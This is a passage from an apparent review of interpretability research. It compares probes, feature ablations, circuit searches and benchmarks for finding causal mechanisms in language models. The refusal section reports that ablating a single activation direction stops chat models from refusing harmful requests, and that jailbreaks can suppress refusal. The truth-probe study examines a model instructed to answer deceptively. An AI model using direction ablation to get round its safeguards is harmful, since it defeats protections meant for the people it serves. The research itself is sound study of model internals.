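After a linear probe's direction is removed from the activations, a new probe can often still predict the property from another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore kept training probes and removing their directions until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict the word from what remained.

Removing directions does some damage whatever they encode, so the researchers also removed equal numbers of random directions for comparison. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer when the word itself was visible in the input. BERT's accuracy in this setting was 94% before any directions were removed.

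| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy after erasing the property | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76% (11%) | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 90% (13%) | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92% (32%) | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 94% (86%) | 83% | 93% |
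| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% (59%) | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83% (59%) | 94% | 94% |

The probes identified phrase boundaries much better than chance, yet erasing this information did not harm BERT's word prediction. Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT seems to rely on that information or something closely related. The large drop for grammatical relations is less informative because erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing that many at random also left the model almost unable to predict the word.

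Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to importance as measured by erasure (rank correlation of about 0.09, p = 0.87). This is weak evidence that no relation exists, because there were only six properties and the number of removed directions varied so much. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a successful probe doesn't guarantee an effect, since one clear case is enough to show this.

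The result for phrase boundaries depends on whether BERT can see the word. When the researchers hid the word and BERT had to predict it from context, erasing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when it can't see the word.

Probe accuracy was also a poor guide to which layers mattered. With the word visible, probes could recover the 12 parts of speech from every layer with over 80% accuracy, but erasing this information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12. With the word hidden, erasing it at layer 3 was among the most damaging, although probes could recover part of speech accurately only towards the last layers.

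Elazar and colleagues caution that their method erases only what a linear probe can find, and that later layers sometimes recovered the property, so a null result doesn't show that the model never uses it. They also caution that erasure can remove information that merely correlates with the property. To check for this, they gave BERT the correct label back and retrained its output layer. Word accuracy recovered to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached 74%.

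### A truth probe and the features behind it

A direction can affect behaviour even if the features most similar to it do not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements "True" or "False" when instructed to answer deceptively. Their probe at layer 20 scored a true statement higher than a false one 98% of the time. Removing the probe's direction from that layer changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements, so the direction had a causal effect.

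They then looked for the SAE features responsible. If feature *i* has direction *d*ᵢ and fires with strength *f*ᵢ, then for a probe with direction *w*

w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

The researchers ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by the size of *w* · *d*ᵢ, which measures how closely each feature aligns with the probe. They also ranked them by the average size of the gradient of the True–False logit difference with respect to *f*ᵢ. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one. The overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features.

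Ablating the features that appeared in both rankings changed 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, ablating 28 shared features changed 12.2% of answers, ablating 28 probe-only features changed 8.5%, and ablating random features changed 1.0%.

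Both rankings leave out how strongly a feature fires. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 that fires at 0.1 adds only 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 that fires at 5 adds 1.5. Ablating a feature that barely fires has little effect, however well it aligns with the probe. The gradient ranking uses the gradient alone, whereas attribution patching with a reference of zero would multiply it by the feature's activation, *f*ᵢ.

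Tiwari and colleagues corrected the probe's side of the comparison by training a mask to select the features that contributed most to the probe's score on real statements. Each set below has 16 features.

| Features ablated | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score, including firing strength | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
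| Largest gradients | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The mask used only the probe and recorded activations, with no gradients or interventions, yet removing the features it chose had almost the same effect as removing the probe's whole direction. This is a better result for observational methods than the paper's title suggests. The method that failed judged the features' importance from the probe's weights alone, without considering their activations on actual inputs.

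It is less clear what the features represent. On 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 86 of the model's 710 "True" answers to "False" (12%) and 4 of its 90 "False" answers to "True" (4%). The ablation mostly made the model less likely to answer "True". It didn't make the model more honest, since accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The results also come from one layer of one model, with one SAE.

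### Selective features in GPT-2 small

People often treat a feature as a good explanation if it fires for one thing and almost nothing else. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested this assumption on the two-name task. An SAE trained on layer 9 activations at the last position of 2,000 of the sentences had at least one feature for each of 16 names. The feature for "Mary" fired strongly when "Mary" was the right answer and weakly when "Mary" was the repeated name. Munigety defined the feature's selectivity as the ratio of its average strengths in these two cases.

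Ablating one of these features lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when the feature's name was the right answer, and had essentially no effect on other sentences, so the features do contribute to the answer. But the most selective features seemed to contribute less. The "Sid" feature had a selectivity of 322 and an effect of 0.34, while the "Jane" feature had a selectivity of 19 and an effect of 1.16. Across ten features, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56.

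This correlation is too fragile to support a general rule. With ten features, one at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time, and comparing ranks instead of raw values weakens it to −0.41. In another of Munigety's experiments, ablating the "Sid" feature had an effect of 0.85 instead of 0.34, which would put it close to the "Mary" feature. The ratio did not predict causal effects well in these data, which is unsurprising. It becomes enormous whenever a feature is almost inactive for the repeated name, and that has no obvious bearing on what the feature does when its name is the answer.

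Munigety also ablated fifteen selective features at once. The average logit difference fell only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still preferred the right name 98.4% of the time. Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways, which is plausible given the backup heads that compensate for ablation in this circuit. But each feature matters mainly for one name, so ablating fifteen of them may remove little more than one relevant feature from any given sentence. Lowering a logit difference of 3.7 by about 0.7 would rarely change the answer, even without redundancy.

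The most useful experiment changed the wording, to sentences such as "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, it was John who handed a drink to". The features fired only 10–20% less strongly, and each still perfectly separated sentences where its name was the answer from sentences that didn't contain the name. But the average effect of ablating a feature fell from 0.89 to 0.42, with a drop from 0.85 to 0.08 for "Sid" and from 0.92 to 0.74 for "Mary". The model's logit difference fell by only 14%, which is too little to explain the weaker ablation effects.

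A feature might therefore remain useful for monitoring after it has lost much of its value for steering. The exact size of the decline is uncertain because Munigety's earlier estimate of the average effect on the original wording was 0.67, not 0.89. Whole heads were more stable. Patching head 9.9 recovered 102% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs on the original wording and 96% on the new one.

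### Heads that pass three tests and fail a fourth

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests whether a head's output can carry a computation into a different prompt when ablating the head damages the task, a probe can read the task from the head's output, and restoring that output repairs the damage. Many researchers would conclude from those three results that the head carries the relevant computation.

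The tests used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on tasks covering arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. In Qwen, zeroing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on clock-time problems and by at most 0.486 nats on any other kind of task. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt positions reversed 82% of the ablation damage, compared with 6% at the answer positions. Information about the task could also be read from the selected heads.

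Quirke then copied the leading head's output from a prompt that asked for addition into a matched prompt that asked for subtraction. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. Since the control involved no change of operation, the effect can't be specific to addition. The scores of other candidate answers rose too, which suggests that the patch transferred general information about the source prompt.

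Quirke's main comparison includes eight heads or sets of heads that repaired at least 70% of the damage when restored at the prompt's positions. None of them cleanly transferred its computation. One Llama head repaired all of the damage on digit problems, but copying it to another prompt changed the source answer's log-probability by only 0.001.

A head can be necessary without determining which operation the model performs, for instance because it carries information about the prompt that later layers use. This seems especially likely for Qwen's leading head on clock times, which is in the first layer. Its only input is the token embeddings, so it might copy the word that names an operation, but its output could hardly contain the result of much computation.

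These models may still have a portable representation of addition. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 examples per task. It was also limited to selected attention heads, while the choice of operation might be in MLP blocks or spread across many components.

It is also unclear whether the test could have detected such a representation. As a check, Quirke added a function vector, an average activation from examples of a task, to prompts that didn't specify what to do, and success rose from 26.7% to 80.0%. But the head experiments required overriding an explicit instruction to do something else, and the vector never did that. In a tiny transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention did override the instruction, raising success from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest control. However, it worked in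 only one of three training runs, and it altered the residual stream instead of a head.

Quirke's results therefore distinguish observational from causal evidence but do not establish where the computation happens. In an extension to problems such as (a + b) × c, one direction in Qwen's activations clearly distinguished addition from subtraction, but intervening on it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts to switch addition to subtraction and 32 to do the reverse. The true success rate could still be as high as 10.9%, and one of the two kinds of switch barely affected the output, which makes its null result less informative.

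### The next name and the final answer

Researchers sometimes use probes to find out when a model reasoning in text has settled on an answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out a confound. Just before a model names a candidate answer, its activations must contain what it needs to produce that name, whether or not that candidate will be its final answer.

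The researchers trained two probes of the same kind on the same activations, one to predict the next name the model would write and the other to predict its final answer. Qwen3.5-4B worked through puzzles with several candidates, and the researchers took the last-layer activation just before it first named a wrong candidate, using only cases where it hadn't yet named the right one. The probe for the next name was correct 96.6% of the time, while the probe for the final answer was correct 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

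An intervention at layer 20 gave a matching result. Han and colleagues replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the activation before another's. The model then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, barely more than the 0.3% without any intervention. This agreement is not very surprising, because the whole state just before a word must contain most of the information that determines that word. Han and colleagues also tried steering along the probe's gradient, but this changed no answers in 400 attempts, even at the position where the model gives its answer, so they drew no conclusion from it.

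The pattern reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its baseline by 23. The model, task, probe and positions all differed from those in the first experiment. An attempt to vary the model and task separately failed because some probes didn't train properly, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. Anyone who uses an answer probe on reasoning text would need to run this comparison for their own model and task.

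### Cheap measures of layer importance

Researchers often estimate a layer's importance with scores that take little compute, instead of running the model without the layer. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) compared five such scores with the rise in loss when the model skips each layer, and with how much each layer's weights change during fine-tuning. The table gives average rank correlations for transformers.

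| Score | With the damage from skipping the layer | With the change during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.47 | −0.66 |
| Resnorm, a training-free diagnostic | 0.46 | −0.89 |
| ShapLoRA, a sensitivity score for placing fine-tuning parameters | −0.08 | 0.22 |
| TELL-TALE, a method for choosing layers to remove | −0.32 | 0.65 |
| Activation size | −0.35 | 0.84 |

Layers with larger activations, which can be measured just by recording them, tended to be less damaging to skip. In these transformers, skipping a layer did the most damage near the input, and the first layer alone often accounted for much of the total. Activations were largest in the late layers, where fine-tuning made its largest changes. Gradients predicted the damage better, as one might expect from a measure of the effect of a small change, but with a correlation of 0.47, they still ranked many layers in the wrong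 order.

The scores behaved differently in Mamba models, which carry information forward in a recurrent state instead of using attention. In these models, all the tested scores correlated positively with both measures. Abbes and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the layers that matter most by one measure also matter most by the other. In every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion parameters, the layers that were most damaging to skip tended to change least in fine-tuning. The correlation was close to zero in the two larger transformers and positive in the standard Mamba models. A score that takes little compute and has been checked against ablation in one architecture may therefore mean something else in another. The comparison is also coarse, because skipping a layer removes everything it writes, and an average over whole layers can't show whether a score would find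 the right heads or neurons.

### Head scores that interventions confirmed

Direct logit attribution did much better in a study of how models respond to the balance of evidence. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M long strings of symbols, such as 50 Bs, 150 Cs and 50 As, followed by a request to answer "various" or "successful". Neither answer was correct. They wanted to know which heads caused the logit difference to change when the string had 150 Bs and 50 Cs instead.

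They computed each head's direct logit attribution at the last position, then subtracted its average under one count from its average under the other:

score = mean of v · (u₁ − u₂) with 150 Bs − mean of v · (u₁ − u₂) with 50 Bs

Here *v* is the vector the head writes, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ belong to the two answers. Because of the subtraction, a head that writes the same vector in both conditions scores zero, however large that vector is. This avoids the problem that ordinary direct logit attribution has with constant outputs.

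Li and colleagues then tested 500 sets of heads for each of four ways of ordering the symbols. The sum of a set's scores had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.92 with the effect of ablating the set, and 0.76 to 0.88 with the effect of patching in average outputs from the other count. The researchers also combined the scores with both interventions to choose small sets of 1 to 12 heads. Ablating these sets removed 65.5–91.6% of the effect, while ablating random sets from the same layers removed only 2–7%.

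Choosing heads by score alone worked almost as well as choosing them with the help of interventions. For three of the four orderings, heads chosen by score alone removed 2 to 5 percentage points more of the effect but did 8 to 11 points worse on patching. For the fourth ordering, the two methods performed about equally well.

Gu and colleagues found that direct logit attribution correlated only weakly with the effect of removing a layer's output. One likely reason Li and colleagues got a different result is that they intervened only at the last position, where heads can affect the prediction directly. Changing the same heads' outputs at the symbols' positions removed less than 6% of the effect. Their scores and interventions also used the same contrast, between two counts of the same symbols. Their result supports using direct logit attribution to compare heads' final outputs, but not to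 trace how the model counted the symbols.

The heads also affected accuracy on a task in ordinary language. The researchers gave the model sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other. The model's accuracy was 77.2% before ablation. Ablating eight heads chosen only on symbol strings, with "yes" and "no" as the answers, lowered it by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads and 15.2 for heads chosen on the language task itself.

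The heads may only help to write "yes" or "no", so this doesn't show that they weigh evidence. Some of the other results support that explanation. When the answers were "cat" and "dog", heads chosen for "various" and "successful" removed 38% of the effect, while heads chosen for "cat" and "dog" removed 64%. At least part of what the method finds therefore seems to be specific to the answer words.

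### Bracket depth and refusal

Two other cases of agreement began with a direction in the activations. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained transformers on four artificial languages that a program can process by counting. In the simplest kind, strings of balanced brackets, the count, or depth, is the number of brackets still open. The researchers trained the models only to predict the next symbol, but probes could recover the depth at each token.

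They didn't test whether the models used this information. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) removed the main direction found by a depth probe while the model was running, and accuracy at predicting the sequence collapsed almost completely. General damage to the model can also cause a collapse, which is why Elazar and colleagues compared erasure with removing random directions. But the result makes sense here, because a model can't reliably tell whether a closing bracket is allowed without tracking how many are open.

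*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction at every layer and position made chat models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These opposite effects are strong evidence because general damage might stop a model from refusing, but is unlikely to make it refuse a harmless request.

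*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) later found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Steering along any of them led to a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones, but several refusal components remained after ablation. An analysis with SAEs suggested that the kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while other features shape the style of each kind.

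*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. It also reports that Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and that a jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. So a direction that passes both an observational and a causal test may not be the only one that would, and it may not represent the concept the researcher first had in mind.

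These cases differ from the failures partly because the property is more closely related to the output. Predicting brackets requires some record of nesting depth, and the refusal direction comes from a contrast between requests that chat models usually refuse and ones they usually accept. By contrast, information about phrase boundaries is much less useful in BERT's last layer when the word it has to predict is already in the input.

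In the successful tests, the researchers also tended to change the same thing they had measured. Singh removed a direction taken from the probe, and Li and colleagues changed the same writes they had scored. Removing the truth probe's whole direction in Gemma also had a clear effect. The mismatch appeared only when the researchers replaced that direction with features chosen for their alignment, regardless of how strongly they fired.

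The strength of the claim matters too. Quirke's heads passed both observational and causal tests, and failed only a test of whether they could carry a computation into another prompt. The refusal direction comes closer to passing a test like that, since adding it changes the model's behaviour on unrelated requests. But refusal is easier to transfer than arithmetic, because a model can refuse almost any request in much the same words, whereas it has to apply addition to the new prompt's numbers.

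## Tests of repeatability and of recovery of known mechanisms

Most of the circuits described so far came from one search on one set of prompts. If a researcher repeats the search with new prompts and gets a different circuit, there are three possible reasons:

- Sampling noise. Researchers estimate each component's importance from a limited number of prompts, so a component that just makes the cutoff in one sample may just miss it in the next.
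- Real differences between prompts. The model may solve some prompts in one way and some in another.
- Several equally good answers. If either of two switches keeps a light on, a search that discards unnecessary parts one at a time will discard whichever switch it tests first and keep the other.

Differences between circuits that come from noise should shrink as the number of prompts grows, while differences that come from equally good circuits or from different ways of solving the task can persist. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts helps to tell these last two causes apart. Equally good circuits should both pass, whereas a circuit for a different way of solving the task should at least partly fail.

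### Repeating a search on resampled prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats circuit discovery as a statistical problem. Researchers want to know the average effect of each edge, or connection between components, over all prompts of some kind, but they can only measure the average over a sample. They then keep the edges that score highest.

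Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small by patching it exactly, then compared its effects across prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half the mean. When they estimated the effects from gradients, using EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

An average can still be reliable with that much variation. Over 100 prompts, its standard error is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean (0.5/√100), and 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean. But a circuit can change a lot between samples if many edges score close to the cutoff.

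Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to see how much circuits changed. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and ran the whole search on each dataset. The table shows the average Jaccard index between pairs of the resulting EAP-IG circuits.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
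|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Naming a later year | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Two circuits of 100 edges with an index of 0.34 would share about 51 edges. The real circuits were often much smaller. On the two-name task in the instruction-tuned Llama, they had 3 to 12 edges depending on the settings, so replacing one or two edges changes the index considerably.

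Circuits were more alike when the researchers generated new datasets (0.79 on average) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80). They infer that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than to sampling noise. This is uncertain because the experiments seem to have differed in other ways. On the two-name task, the instruction-tuned Llama's bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, compared with 22% for circuits from newly generated datasets. Resampling can't explain the 69%, since the same search on the original data had the same error.

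Changing the search settings changed the circuit even when the data stayed fixed. For the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one version of EAP-IG found 28 edges and another found 10, and the overlap score implies that they shared only 3. The versions used different replacement values and combined scores across prompts differently. Yet the two circuits' answers differed from the model's about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. In GPT-2 small, the researchers varied many settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the same task. Of 32,491 possible edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only 7 appeared in more than 80% of them.

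Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. In the table above, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets that standard. They add that instability is consistent with there being several valid circuits but doesn't prove that there are. Other work has found several valid circuits in toy networks by enumerating every circuit.

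### Prompt families in the two-name task

Averaging over prompts makes sense if the model treats them all alike. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, checked this by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt with a method called ACC++. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards through the attention heads:

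1. Pick a head and a pair of positions, such as the last word and the "Mary" it attends to.
2. Split what each earlier component wrote into the directions that the head's query and key matrices respond to. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Remove the most influential signals from the attention calculation until the attention weight falls below a threshold.
4. Repeat the process for the heads that wrote those signals.

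The method needs only one run of the model per prompt, although it also recomputes the attention weights with signals removed. Its circuits therefore explain why heads attended where they did, but not what caused an MLP block to write a signal.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the right name came first or second in the sentence. In Pythia-160M, the groups were smaller and more numerous, and they followed the wording of the sentence. Since each circuit came from a single prompt, variation in the sample of prompts can't explain why the groups match the templates so closely.

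Head 9.9, one of the name movers, was active in both of GPT-2's groups but received very different signals. When the right name came second, four heads marked it with a signal that an automated labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". That signal was unavailable when the right name came first, so head 9.9 relied on more general signals about repeated structure. A list of components would not show this difference, and a circuit averaged over both orders could mix two ways of finding the name.

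This is fairly good evidence of a real difference between prompts. But a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of GPT-2's signals had descriptions that fit significantly better than chance. Franco and colleagues also didn't test whether a circuit from one group could do the other group's task, so they can't say how much the difference affects the output.

### Rare words and common words

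Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran such a test by varying how common the words in a prompt were. In their copying task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and has to repeat the target. The same rule solves the task whether the words are rare or common.

The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training data and matched the bands for word length. For a fifth condition, they mixed the bands, choosing words in proportion to their frequency. They made three sets of prompts for each condition and found a circuit for each set in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits in total.

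They used ACDC, a search algorithm from 2023 that starts with the full network and tests its edges one at a time. It replaces each edge's value with the value from a corrupted prompt, and removes the edge if the output changes by less than a set threshold. In the corrupted prompts, random words replaced the five repeated words. The circuits kept between 3% and 31% of the edges on average, and each one outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size.

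At first sight, the models seem to process rare and common words differently. In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same frequency band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for pairs from different bands. The gap was similar in the other models and statistically reliable in all five. Rarer words also had larger circuits in the four larger models.

However, the gap is much smaller than the variation between repeated searches. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three of its circuits. The circuits still worked on one another's prompts. Across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on another prompt set from the same band averaged 99.0–101.7% of its accuracy on its own set.

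Circuits also worked on other bands, with accuracy averaging 2 to 3 percentage points lower than on their own band. In the largest model, however, the circuits were not quite interchangeable. Its circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but its circuits for more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, because the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones.

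In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. In the largest model, however, the edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuit's accuracy on their own, because different searches had kept different routes.

Another test started with the edges common to all five conditions (the core) and added those specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. In every model, the gain on the circuit's own band equals the gap between the core and the full circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that edges found in only one condition contribute very little. The test may therefore have added all of a circuit's edges outside the core. If so, it is further evidence that whole circuits transfer, but little evidence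 about the band-specific edges.

### A small advantage that depends on the ablation

In this test, a circuit's accuracy advantage on its own band was between 0.016 and 0.029. The advantage was statistically significant in all five models when the researchers replaced the missing edges with values from corrupted prompts (resampling). It was not significant in any model when they used averages, and it almost disappeared when they used zeros. They conclude that the advantage is probably an artefact of resampling.

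The advantage may depend on the type of ablation, but the evidence for this is weak. In the three largest models, the estimated advantage under mean ablation was 0.048 to 0.069, which is larger than under resampling, but it was not significant because the estimates varied more. Zero ablation reduced the same models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for any advantage to show. It is safer to conclude that any specialisation on this task is small.

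A separate experiment swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. The swaps were made at the layer where they worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. At the last layer, the state mostly has to encode the answer, so this result reveals little about how the model computed it.

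The researchers found one real effect of word frequency. Measured with the logit lens, the models settled on rare words later, at 78–90% of their depth compared with 61–72% for common words. The delay was already present in the full models, and it also appeared with a tuned lens.

The main analyses were repeated on subject–verb agreement, with 75 more circuits. The circuits again differed in their edges but worked across bands, and the edges shared by most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Rarer words did not have larger circuits in this task, so that pattern seems to be specific to the copying task.

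### Keeping edges that the search rejected

How good a circuit appears depends on which edges the test leaves intact. Suppose ACDC keeps one of a head's 50 outgoing edges. An edge-level test preserves only that edge, while a source-level test preserves all 50 because the head is the source of at least one selected edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that most circuit studies work at the level of whole components, which amounts to source-level testing.

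For the edges common to all five conditions, the source-level test gave accuracies of 51–99%, compared with 12–62% for the edge-level test. The difference grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest. A source-level test can therefore make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. It is still a reasonable test of whether a set of heads and MLP blocks is sufficient, but its result is not evidence for the particular edges.

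### Would the method notice a real difference?

The method could have found no specialisation between frequency bands because it never detects any. To rule this out, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt determined which rule applied. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it. The other was to ignore the earlier text and answer from a fixed table memorised in training.

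Seven of the models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked whether the rules relied on different components. In six models, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse.

The search detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79, while circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Each circuit was almost perfectly accurate on its own rule, but accuracy fell to 58% on the other. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other.

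This control makes the result for word frequency much more convincing, but it involved an unusually clean split between attention and MLP blocks, and a model might treat rare words differently in a subtler way. The researchers estimate that their test would reliably detect an own-band advantage only if it were at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also scored each edge once for all token positions, so they could have missed cases where two bands use the same edge at different positions.

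Their evidence suggests that noise and redundancy both play a part. When they ranked edges by EAP-IG instead, most band-specific edges fell below the cutoff for a circuit of the same size. Small differences between samples can therefore decide which of several adequate sets of edges survives. Keeping only the edges found in most of the repeated searches raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. This fits *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, where filtering out unstable components also worked. It is less clear whether the model runs several independent pathways at once, and settling that would require ablating several circuits together.

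### Building a transformer around a known circuit

A method could return the same wrong circuit every time, so repeatability doesn't show that the circuit is correct. To check correctness, researchers need networks whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, a tool from 2023, produces such networks by compiling a short program into a transformer's weights. These networks are poor substitutes for trained models, because most of their weights and activations are zero and no two features share the same neurons.

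Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic networks to follow known circuits. They assigned each step of a program to particular heads or MLP blocks, then trained the transformer to meet three conditions:

- It gives the right answer on ordinary inputs.
- Swapping the activations for one step between two inputs changes the output in the same way as swapping that step in the program.
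- Swapping the activations of components outside the circuit doesn't change the output.

Without the last condition, parts outside the intended circuit often influenced the answer. Of the collection's 86 transformers, 85 implement small programs and one implements a simplified version of the two-name circuit.

On 16 of these models, ACDC and EAP-IG identified the true edges about equally well, while plain EAP did poorly. The models' gradients were very small, which may have put EAP at an unfair disadvantage. Zero-ablating components outside the circuits also had some effect. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the intended circuits may therefore not fully describe how the models work, though they also regard zero ablation as unreliable. Each model performs only one task, so success on these models doesn't guarantee success on a language model.

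The *MIB* benchmark includes another transformer trained to use a known circuit for the two-name task. The best method, a version of EAP-IG, ranked a true edge above a false one 81% of the time. A method that compares what one component writes with what another reads, without intervening, did so 71% of the time. For exact patching of each edge, the figure was 28%, below the 44% for random scores. The researchers suggest that they used too few prompts for exact patching, or that testing edges one at a time is misleading. It is hard to see why either would produce a result worse than chance, and this is only one model. But exact patching was the best method at reproducing GPT-2 small's behaviour on the same task, so success on one kind of test doesn't guarantee success on the other.

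### Recovering circuits from recordings alone

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, a method that uses observational data. It predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components, using a linear regression that sets weak connections to zero. On 16 InterpBench programs and the two-name task, it recovered the known circuits about as accurately as EAP and EAP-IG, with much less computation.

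This is surprising because correlations between activations can be very misleading. The benchmark may make the problem easier than in an ordinary model. Gupta and colleagues write that their training makes components outside the circuit constant on the task's inputs, and a constant can't correlate with anything. If so, there would be few informative activations that the model doesn't use to distort the regression. Yin and colleagues describe the method as a way to find which components depend on which, and don't claim to measure the size of each causal effect.

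*Sparse Transformer* (2026) proposes a natural-language test model whose neurons are easier to interpret. In one example, a circuit of 11 neurons reproduced 95% of the model's probability for the word "eat", and removing those neurons left 20% of it. However, the researchers found this circuit by ablation, so unlike an InterpBench circuit, it can't serve as an independent answer key.

### When the score prefers the wrong circuit

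A search can also fail because its score ranks a worse circuit above a better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on ten InterpBench models and four tasks with published circuits. They swapped some parts of each reference circuit for others to make many alternatives of the same size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence on one set of prompts. On another set, they measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model or, for the later-year task, an acceptable year.

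When values from other prompts replaced the missing parts, the worse of two altered circuits scored better on faithfulness in 0.7–16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. Some disagreement is inevitable because a circuit can change the probabilities without changing the top answer. When an altered circuit scored better on faithfulness than the reference under this replacement, the loss was usually under 1 percentage point.

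Zero ablation produced much worse mistakes than resampling. In one InterpBench model, it ranked an altered circuit above the known mechanism in 72% of comparisons, and those altered circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. The comparison somewhat favours resampling because the researchers also used it to measure how often the answers matched.

The problem also affected real searches. Among circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and another method on the four published tasks, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness under resampling in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the replacement values surrounding a circuit, which alter its inputs, so a circuit can score higher because it handles those values well. In support, they reversed 96 of 100 persistent mistakes by restoring selected signals from the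 intact model. However, they chose both the mistakes and the signals, so this result doesn't show how often altered inputs are the cause in general.

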